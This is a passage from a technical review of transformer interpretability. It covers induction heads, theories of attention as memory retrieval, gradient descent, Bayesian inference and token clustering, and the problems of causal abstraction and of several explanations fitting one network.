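In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started out as induction heads: their induction scores were high early and fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their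 attention diversifies. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does substantial harm, which counts against this second explanation. If induction is a stepping stone, a model may need induction heads to learn few-shot tasks even though the finished model can do without them. Testing this would require removing the heads during training.

Later studies agree that the answer depends on what one measures:

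- *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in three models: removing function-vector heads harms few-shot learning more, and removing induction heads harms the token-loss difference more. Models that gain layers during training or reuse their layers in a loop depend more on induction heads than the ordinary model does.
- *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) uses artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing as many other heads had little effect.
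- *Reading Without a Reader* measures how well models complete copied sequences. In Pythia-70M, removing the top induction head lowered the score by 1.41, but removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Across the eight models, a higher induction score went with more in-context learning, but the correlation of 0.57 was not significant ($p = 0.139$).

### A theory of the sudden jump

None of these experiments explains why the heads form so abruptly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive an explanation for the first half of the mechanism, the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. They consider a single head that must output the previous token at each position. They use Bayesian statistics to calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights. The two candidates are uniform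 attention over the whole sequence and attention to the previous token alone.

The softmax makes the change abrupt. If the previous token scores $s$ and the other $L-1$ tokens in the sequence score 0, the previous token receives $e^s/(e^s + L - 1)$ of the attention. For 25 tokens, $s = 1$ raises this share only from 0.04 to 0.10, while $s = 5$ raises it to 0.86. The preference for small weights imposes a cost that grows with $s^2$. A small step away from uniform attention therefore costs something and gains little, and only a large step pays off. The score must reach about $\ln L$ before the previous token gets half the attention, so the cost of that step is roughly proportional to $\ln^2 L$. The benefit is proportional to $P/L$, where $P$ is the number of training sequences. The two balance when

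$$P \sim L \ln^2 L$$

Above this threshold, the best pattern switches abruptly from uniform to previous-token attention. By this rule, doubling the sequence length from 25 to 50 roughly triples the data required. The theory also predicts that linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, will change gradually, first attending to the whole sequence and then shifting towards the previous token.

Lavie and colleagues checked these predictions on small networks. With softmax attention, the head switched at about 300 training sequences, close to the predicted number. This happened both under ordinary training and when they sampled networks from the Bayesian distribution. The threshold also changed with sequence length and vocabulary size as predicted. With linear attention, the previous-token pattern emerged gradually.

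This is a good quantitative test of the theory in its own setting, but the theory matches language models less closely. It compares networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas the 2022 jump occurs during a single training run. The attention head in the theory also has no causal mask and learns directly to output the previous token. A language model has no such target, and a previous-token head helps it only if a later head uses that head's output. Lavie and colleagues propose studying a two-layer model with a causal mask next, and say this might change the kind of transition.

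Researchers could test the theory more directly by training two language models on the same text, one with softmax attention and one with linear attention, and saving frequent checkpoints. If previous-token heads formed just as abruptly with linear attention, softmax would not explain the abruptness.

### Results that would overturn each claim

| Claim | Evidence so far | Result that would overturn it |
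|---|---|---|
| Some heads attend to the token after an earlier match and raise its score | Both scores on random tokens, in models up to 13 billion parameters | The scores collapse when the length of the repeated sequence varies |
| Induction heads supply most of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models | Ablation in models with up to six layers | Most of the difference survives when the heads' outputs are averages instead of zeros |
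| They supply most of it in large models | Correlation up to 13 billion parameters; ablation up to 7 billion shows a contribution, not a majority | Removing every head with a high induction score leaves more than half of it |

Evidence from models with more than a billion parameters already counts against the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning. To revive the claim, researchers would have to show that removing induction heads but keeping function-vector heads lowers accuracy much more than removing random heads from the same layers. Matching the layers is important because induction heads cluster in the early and middle layers, where removing any head might do more or less damage than it would elsewhere.

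## When a theory's description of attention is more than an analogy

The claim that a model has induction heads directly describes what the model does, namely which token a head attends to and which token's score rises as a result. Other theories describe attention in the terms of another field, as memory retrieval, gradient descent, Bayesian inference or a cloud of interacting particles. Such a description is an interpretive mapping, which pairs parts of the model with parts of the theory. A mapping can be consistent and still apply equally well to a network that has learned nothing. A demonstrated equivalence, by contrast, is a proof or test that the model and the theory compute the same thing, on stated inputs and within a stated error.

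Turning a mapping into an equivalence takes four things:

- Stated conditions: the theory has to say which architectures, inputs and settings it covers.
- Weights that training reaches: a hand-built construction only shows what is possible.
- An error bound: "approximately Bayesian" rules nothing out until someone says how far the output may stray.
- A distinctive prediction: at least one measurable consequence has to differ from what rival descriptions imply.

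### Attention as memory retrieval

A Hopfield network is a memory that stores patterns and, given a damaged or partial pattern, returns the stored one that fits best. The classical version works with two-valued units. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended it to vectors of real numbers. Let the stored patterns be $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the current state $\xi$. The network has an energy

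$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{j} e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\, \xi \cdot \xi + \text{constant}$$

and lowers it with the update

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_j p_j\, x_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot \xi}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\, x_m \cdot \xi}}$$

If the state is a head's query $q_i$, the patterns are the keys $k_j$ that the head can attend to, and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, then the numbers $p_j$ are exactly the attention weights $A_{ij}$.

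The Hopfield network returns a mixture of keys, whereas a head returns a mixture of values. Ramsauer and colleagues first multiply the result by $W_V$, which makes each value a function of its key, and then reach the transformer's formula by computing the values directly from the residual stream. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes the exact match more narrowly, for a single head whose projection matrices are all the identity. The difference between keys and values matters for an induction head. In `red fox saw red`, the head matches a record of `red` in the key at position 2 and copies `fox` from that position. If the key held only the record of `red`, no choice of $W_V$ could turn that key into `fox`.

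The match between $p_j$ and $A_{ij}$ is an identity between formulas, so it holds for every softmax head whatever its weights, in a random network as well as in GPT-2. It therefore doesn't predict where a trained head will attend.

The theorems about retrieval are more informative because they have conditions that a head could fail to meet. Define the separation $\Delta_i$ of a pattern as $x_i \cdot x_i$ minus its largest dot product with any other pattern, and let $M$ be the length of the longest pattern. If the query and the memory's resting point are both within $1/(2\beta M)$ of $x_i$, one update lands within

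$$2e\,(N-1)\,M\,e^{-\beta \Delta_i}$$

of $x_i$. Take 50 keys of length 8, all at right angles, in a head with $d_k = 64$. The separation is 64 and $\beta$ is 1/8, so the limit on the error is 0.71, or 9% of a key's length. (When the query equals the key, the actual error is only 0.13.) But the theorem covers only queries within 0.5 of the key. A query three times as long in the same direction would attend to that key even more sharply, yet it lies far outside the limit. Because a transformer computes queries and keys with different matrices, nothing keeps them close together. Sharp attention alone therefore doesn't show that a head satisfies the theorem.

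The capacity theorem also guarantees very few patterns in low dimensions, although the number of random patterns that the memory can store grows exponentially with their dimension. With 75 dimensions and the settings in one of the paper's two examples, including $\beta = 1$, the formula guarantees about 11 patterns. The true capacity may be much higher, but this guarantee is of little use for a head that attends over thousands of keys.

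Ramsauer and colleagues also examined trained BERT models. For each head, they counted how many of the largest attention weights it takes to reach a total of 0.90, and took the median over many texts. They read this number as the size of a metastable state, a resting point of the memory that averages several similar patterns. For a text of 512 tokens, the classes are:

| Tokens that carry 90% of the weight | Reading in the theory | Where it is common |
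|---|---|---|
| More than 256 | Average over nearly everything | Lower layers |
| 65 to 256 | Large metastable state | Middle layers |
| 17 to 64 | Medium metastable state | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Small metastable state or a single pattern | Middle layers |

These counts are a useful measure of how widely each head spreads its attention, but they can be obtained without the theory. A head that puts 95% of its weight on a separator marker falls into the last class, as if it had retrieved a memory, but later work on attention sinks suggests that such heads often do almost nothing. We would also expect heads with random weights to fall into the first class, because their attention is nearly uniform.

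The word "metastable" also implies that the state would persist under further updates, which the counts don't test. A researcher could test this by feeding the mixture of keys back in as a new query and checking whether the head attends to the same tokens again. The test would be informative only for sharp heads, because nearly uniform attention would also tend to repeat itself.

The theory has been more useful for designing new layers. Hopfield layers, which are based on it, set new records on three of four benchmarks where each example is a set of items with a single label. On the fourth, where the task is to detect whether a picture contains a fox, the Hopfield layer scored 64.05 and the best competing method scored 73.8. These results are not evidence about what the heads of an ordinary transformer learn.

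### In-context learning as gradient descent

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a transformer can handle a few-shot prompt by training a small model inside itself, by gradient descent, as it reads the examples. For linear regression the correspondence takes only a few lines. Suppose the prompt contains $n$ pairs $(x_j, y_j)$, and the small model predicts $w \cdot x$. Its loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_j (w \cdot x_j - y_j)^2$$

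Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_j y_j\, x_j, \qquad w \cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_j (x_j \cdot x_q)\, y_j$$

The second formula is the prediction for a new input $x_q$. It is also the output of an attention head without the softmax, if the keys are the inputs $x_j$, the query is $x_q$, the values are the answers $y_j$, and the output matrix multiplies by $\eta/n$.

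With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and $\eta = 0.4$, gradient descent reaches $w = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$ and predicts 6. The head computes scores of 3 and 6, multiplies them by the values 2 and 4, and scales the sum of 30 by 0.2 to get the same prediction, 6.

The formula for one step of gradient descent also describes a memory that stores each answer under its input and, apart from scaling, an average of answers weighted by similarity, so one step can't distinguish these theories. A second step can, because gradient descent then works on the remaining errors. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first step gives $w = 1$ and leaves errors of 1 and 2. The second step adds $0.1 \times (1 + 4) = 0.5$ to $w$, so the prediction for 3 is 4.5. A second layer that repeated the first layer's sum would predict 6. The gradient-descent theory thus predicts that the first layer will replace the answers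 stored at the example positions with the remaining errors.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear-attention models on regression prompts. A single trained layer made nearly the same predictions as one well-tuned step of gradient descent. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and came closer to a variant that also transforms the inputs. These results satisfy most of the four requirements, because the conditions are explicit, training reaches the weights, and the error is measurable. They establish an equivalence for linear attention on regression problems.

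Extending the theory to language models is much harder. In 2023, Shen and colleagues objected that it relies on models trained specifically on prompts of this kind, or on weights designed by hand, while language models learn from ordinary text. They also compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in a pretrained language model and found that the two behave differently. For example, a gradient step on all the examples at once ignores their order, but a language model's answers often depend on it.

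A single softmax head also can't reproduce gradient descent's predictions in the example above, which are 6 for an input of 3 and −6 for an input of −3. The head takes a weighted average of the values 2 and 4, so its result before the output matrix always lies between 2 and 4, and no fixed scaling can turn that into both 6 and −6. Several heads with opposite signs could approximate the linear sum, but that is a different construction and needs its own evidence. Yin and Steinhardt later found that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, but this doesn't rule out gradient descent, since a function vector could in principle come from something like it. For language models, the gradient-descent description remains an interpretive mapping.

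### Attention as Bayesian inference

The theory of constrained belief updating is a narrow Bayesian claim about one layer and one known process. A broader claim is that transformers in general perform Bayesian inference on their context, starting with a prior over the possible sources of a text and revising it with each token.

Every language model is Bayesian in a weak sense. A model that gives a probability for each next token defines a probability for every whole text, and its predictions are the correct conditional probabilities under that distribution. This holds even for an untrained network, so the claim that a model is Bayesian can be false only if someone specifies the prior, or at least a property that it must have.

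Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) specified the prior and trained small transformers on tasks with a known exact Bayesian answer. In one task, the model must infer a one-to-one mapping from examples. With four items and four labels, seeing two pairs rules out 22 of the 24 possible mappings, and each of the two unused labels has a probability of 1/2 for the next item. The transformers came very close to the exact probabilities, and networks of similar size without attention did much worse.

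That is good evidence that the outputs are equivalent on those tasks. It doesn't show how the model computes them, because a model could reach the same 1/2 by attending to the labels already used and lowering their scores, without representing any of the 24 mappings. Agarwal and colleagues propose that attention retrieves the relevant evidence and the MLPs update the belief. On that account, the attention pattern shows which evidence the model retrieves, but not the Bayesian update.

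Nobody knows the prior for a large language model, so Falck and colleagues (2024) tested a property that Bayesian predictions must have under any prior when the order of the data carries no information. The probability of an outcome, given the data so far, must equal its expected probability after the next observation. Statisticians call such a sequence of predictions a martingale.

Suppose someone who knows nothing about a coin sees three heads in four tosses. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the probability of heads on the next toss is 4/6, or 0.667. It rises to 5/7 after another head and falls to 4/7 after a tail. The average is

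$$0.667 \times 0.714 + 0.333 \times 0.571 = 0.667$$

as the rule requires. A model that gave 0.80 after a head and 0.60 after a tail would average 0.733. It would expect its own opinion to rise before seeing any new evidence, and no prior that ignores order allows that.

Falck and colleagues found violations in several large language models and concluded that their in-context learning isn't Bayesian. This conclusion assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their probability. Text isn't exchangeable, and a model trained on it might reasonably expect streaks in a list of coin tosses, even if the prompt says the tosses are independent. Such a model could still be Bayesian under a different prior.

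The two studies are compatible, because a small transformer trained on data from a known prior can learn that prior's predictions even if a language model trained on the web fails to apply the prior a statistician would choose for a coin. Both studies test outputs, so one could run the same tests on a Mamba model, which has no attention. Evidence that attention itself does something Bayesian has to come from its weights, as in the Mess3 experiments.

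### Whether tokens cluster as the theory predicts

Another description treats tokens as particles that attract one another. In its simplest version, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, there are no MLPs and no causal mask, every token is a vector of length 1, and depth is a continuous time $t$. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_m}}$$

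where $P_i$ removes the part of the movement that would change the vector's length. As Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, explains, the tokens eventually gather at a single point, but first they spend long periods in several separate clusters.

Two tokens are enough to see why the clusters last. If $u$ is their dot product, the equation gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\,(1-u^2)\,\frac{e^{\beta u}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\beta u}}$$

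The right-hand side is positive for any $u$ between −1 and 1, so the tokens always approach each other. When they are at right angles ($u = 0$), the rate is 0.54 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.013 for $\beta = 5$, so the sharper attention makes them approach about 40 times more slowly. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, analyse how such clusters form when the tokens start spread evenly over the sphere.

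The theory also says that an interaction energy, the sum of $e^{\beta x_i \cdot x_j}$ over all pairs up to a constant factor, rises steadily with depth. A series of forum posts from 2026 tested these predictions on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, a model that applies the same layer again and again. The first post, *Part 1*, measured the share of token pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.9, which is 1 when all the tokens have merged:

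| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, 12 passes (its normal depth) | About 0 | 1.0 by about the third pass |
| ALBERT-base, extended depth | About 1.0 | 1.0 by about the third pass |
| ALBERT-xlarge, 48 passes | Below about 0.30 | Not reported |
| GPT-2 small | 0.87 to 0.97 | Not reported |
| GPT-2 Large | Between about 0.01 and 0.16 | About 0.75 |

The post concludes that clustering is real and comes from the architecture. But where it compares trained and untrained versions of a model, the untrained version clusters more. The energy also generally rose steadily in the untrained models but in none of the trained ones. The theory therefore describes random networks better than trained ones. The follow-up, *transformers resist their own architecture*, argues that training adjusts the weights to counteract the collapse into clusters.

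That argument fits the data, but the measurements support it less directly than they seem to. The method for finding clusters accepts a group of two tokens, so it would find some clusters in almost any set of points. Tokens can also have high cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to attraction. If every token vector contains the same component, three times as long as the token-specific part, any two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.9 even when their specific parts are at right angles. Subtracting the average vector at each layer before measuring would show how much of GPT-2 small's high score comes from such a shared component.

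Random weights also differ from identity matrices, and *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, 2026) offers a better theory of untrained networks. It proves that noise from random value matrices prevents the collapse to one cluster, and that two tokens can settle at opposite points of the sphere. Consistent with this, untrained GPT-2 Large, whose layers have different random weights, does not fully collapse. Untrained ALBERT does, but it reuses the same random weights throughout, so it lacks the new noise at each layer that the result seems to depend on.

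In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) study an idealised model in which training changes only the MLPs. They find that tokens cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle, and can escape near the end. The forum measurements of trained GPT-2 Large show almost the reverse, with tokens moving apart through most of the network and coming closer again only in the last layers. This suggests that the theorem doesn't describe GPT-2 Large, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because GPT-2's attention weights were trained as well.

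*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports a better match in a 24-layer language model. Its token vectors form groups that point in similar directions, and the groups persist in the deeper layers even with the MLPs and normalisation that the theory omits. However, the researchers forced the model's matrices to satisfy the theory's conditions, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training leads to such matrices. They also observed similar clustering in GPT-2 without this constraint, which is more relevant, though the comparison with untrained GPT-2 Large suggests that training may contribute little to the clustering.

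### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

The four readings so far mostly match formulas or outputs. Causal abstraction is stricter, because it requires a change to the network's internal state to have the same effect as the corresponding change to the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this requirement formally and shows how much meeting it depends on the way one translates between the network and the algorithm.

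The algorithm is a diagram of variables, each computed from earlier ones. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One algorithm for such text has a single intermediate variable that records the order of the names. The algorithm outputs the second name if the first is repeated (A and B, then A) and the first name if the second is repeated (A and B, then B).

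An interchange intervention sets this variable to the value it has on another text. The mango sentence repeats the second name. If we insert the variable's value from a sentence that repeats the first name, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". We then make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether it also outputs "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

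The network has no labelled slot for the order of the names, so the swap needs an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that translates a hidden state $h$ into new coordinates. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on both texts and compute $\phi(h)$ for each.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the other text.
3. Translate back with $\phi^{-1}$, put the result into the network, and run the remaining layers.

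The definition allows $\phi$ to be any invertible function, but researchers usually restrict it to rotations and other linear maps because they assume that networks store each piece of information in a linear subspace. They train $\phi$ by gradient descent to make the network's answers match the algorithm's.

### When the alignment map does the computing

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. Their assumptions are fairly mild. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of texts is. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input and must have states that lead to each possible answer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with some room left over in each layer.

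The proof relies on the map's ability to compute the algorithm's variable itself. Because each hidden state belongs to only one input, $\phi$ can act as a lookup table that identifies the input, computes the variable from it, and writes the result into one coordinate. It keeps all other information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ looks up the algorithm's new output and returns a hidden state from which the network produces that output. Sutter and colleagues build the map this way layer by layer, so the match holds for every combination of swaps even if the network never computed the variable.

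Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps, at least for some algorithms. They tried the task with names on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two larger sizes learn it. But with a flexible non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every step from the first.

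The 100% figure means that the random network's output agrees with the algorithm after the swaps, which pass through the trained map, not that the network completes the sentences correctly on its own. An invertible map can't help when both texts are the same, because the swap then changes nothing and the network gives its own wrong answer. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside the interchange accuracy therefore shows when the network can't do the task. It wouldn't expose a wrong algorithm fitted to a network that does solve the task, which is the case the theorem covers.

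A smaller experiment shows that flexible maps can hide differences between layers. A three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors agree in being equal or unequal. With linear maps, the variables for the two equalities were easy to find in the first layers and much harder to find in the third, which seemed to show where the network computes them. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared, and even a random network exceeded 80% accuracy. However, none of the maps worked for an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes the answer from the copy. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their map, so their claim about "any algorithm" means that a suitable map exists, not that they could train one.

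The usual reply is to restrict the maps. With linear maps, interchange accuracy in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model roughly followed the model's ability to do the task as training progressed, as a useful measure should. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction to linear maps intuitively appealing but say they cannot justify it formally, and linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant information is stored linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

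A second safeguard is to test the map on new material. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, the non-linear maps failed. A map that has memorised how to handle particular names is a small version of the lookup table in the proof. New names don't remove the problem in principle, because a more general map might still succeed without the network's help, but they make this harder. Fitting the same kind of map to random copies of the network, the null model described earlier, would show how much of the fit comes from the map itself. For the non-linear maps on the task with names, all of the fit comes from the map.

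Attention weights can be measured directly, so testing a theory that predicts them requires no alignment map. Constrained belief updating does use a map from the residual stream to beliefs, which must be linear, but its prediction that $A_{i+1,\,j} = \lambda A_{ij}$ doesn't depend on that map. If the measured weights decayed at another rate, even a flexible map couldn't make the prediction fit.

### Many explanations for one network

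Even when the map is restricted, several explanations may pass the same test. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched through the possible explanations of very small networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they found many incompatible ones, including for random networks, and that many remained even after they kept only minimal circuits that were faithful to the network's behaviour. Sutter and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of it.

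A network small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its four hidden units are:

- $a$, which is 1 if only $x$ is 1;
- $b$, which is 1 if only $y$ is 1;
- $c$, which is 1 if at least one input is 1;
- $d$, which is 1 if both are 1.

The network outputs 1 when $a + b + c - d$ is greater than 1/2. Setting some of the units to zero gives 16 possible circuits, including the full network and the empty one. Six give the correct output on all four inputs, and the two minimal ones are $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$. As an explanation, the first means that the network detects each of the two acceptable cases, while the second means that it detects "at least one" and subtracts "both". The two circuits share no units, and neither is simpler.

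Interchange interventions can reveal more than ablation here. If the output depended only on $a$ and $b$, replacing their values with those from another input would produce that input's answer. This works for 12 of the 16 combinations of inputs. It fails for the 4 where the original input's answer is 1 and the other's is 0, because $c$ and $d$ still make the output 1. The explanation with $c$ and $d$ fails just as often. A third explanation, in which the network computes the answer twice and outputs 1 if either copy does, correctly predicts the result of all 16 swaps of either pair.

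*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts this in general terms. An interpretability task consists of the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. If $q$ is a question, $q(N)$ the network's answer and $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ gives, the total error is the average

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

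where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. Identifiability thus depends on the questions and the permitted explanations as well as on the network. In the example above, the task is not identifiable if the questions concern only which small circuits give the right answers. Adding questions about swaps rules out both minimal circuits.

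The paper distinguishes two sources of ambiguity, with different remedies. When the evidence is too thin to choose between explanations, as when many probes fit the same activations, it helps to allow fewer kinds of explanation. When the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, like the two pairs of units, it helps to ask more searching questions. Asking fewer questions never helps if some allowed explanation is exactly right, because every explanation that fits the correct answers to the full set also fits those to the smaller one. Where ambiguity remains, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of just the one the method returned.

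Two incompatible explanations can both have high interchange accuracy, so we can't say the evidence favours one until we have tested its rivals the same way.

### One true algorithm or a useful description

Researchers disagree about how much this ambiguity matters. Realists think a network implements a particular algorithm, and they aim to find it. They can treat the third explanation of the small network as vindication, since better experiments replaced two partial explanations with a complete one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism, but points out that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because evidence that fits several algorithms equally well can't establish which one the network implements.

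Simplicity is a natural and common way to choose among explanations that fit, but sometimes the candidates are equally simple. Sometimes a symmetry of the network exchanges the candidates, and then no rule that respects the symmetry can rank one above another.

The pragmatic view, which the paper favours, judges an explanation by what it lets people predict and control. Several explanations can be good by this standard, just as a street map and an underground map of the same city can both be useful. The description of the small network as $a$ and $b$ predicts every ordinary output, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict those outputs. But switching off $a$ and $b$ would not make the network output 0, because the other pair would still work. A useful description therefore still has to be tested for its intended use, with the same null models and error estimates as a realist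 one. Otherwise, its success on the cases tested could be luck.

The choice between the two views affects what counts as enough evidence for a theory of attention. A fixed positional preference and constrained belief updating fit the attention decay in a single Mess3 model equally well, and either is good enough to predict that model's attention on new sequences. But only belief updating predicts how the decay rate will change after retraining at another value of $x$. A pragmatist who needs that prediction must therefore answer the realist's question of which description is right about the cause.
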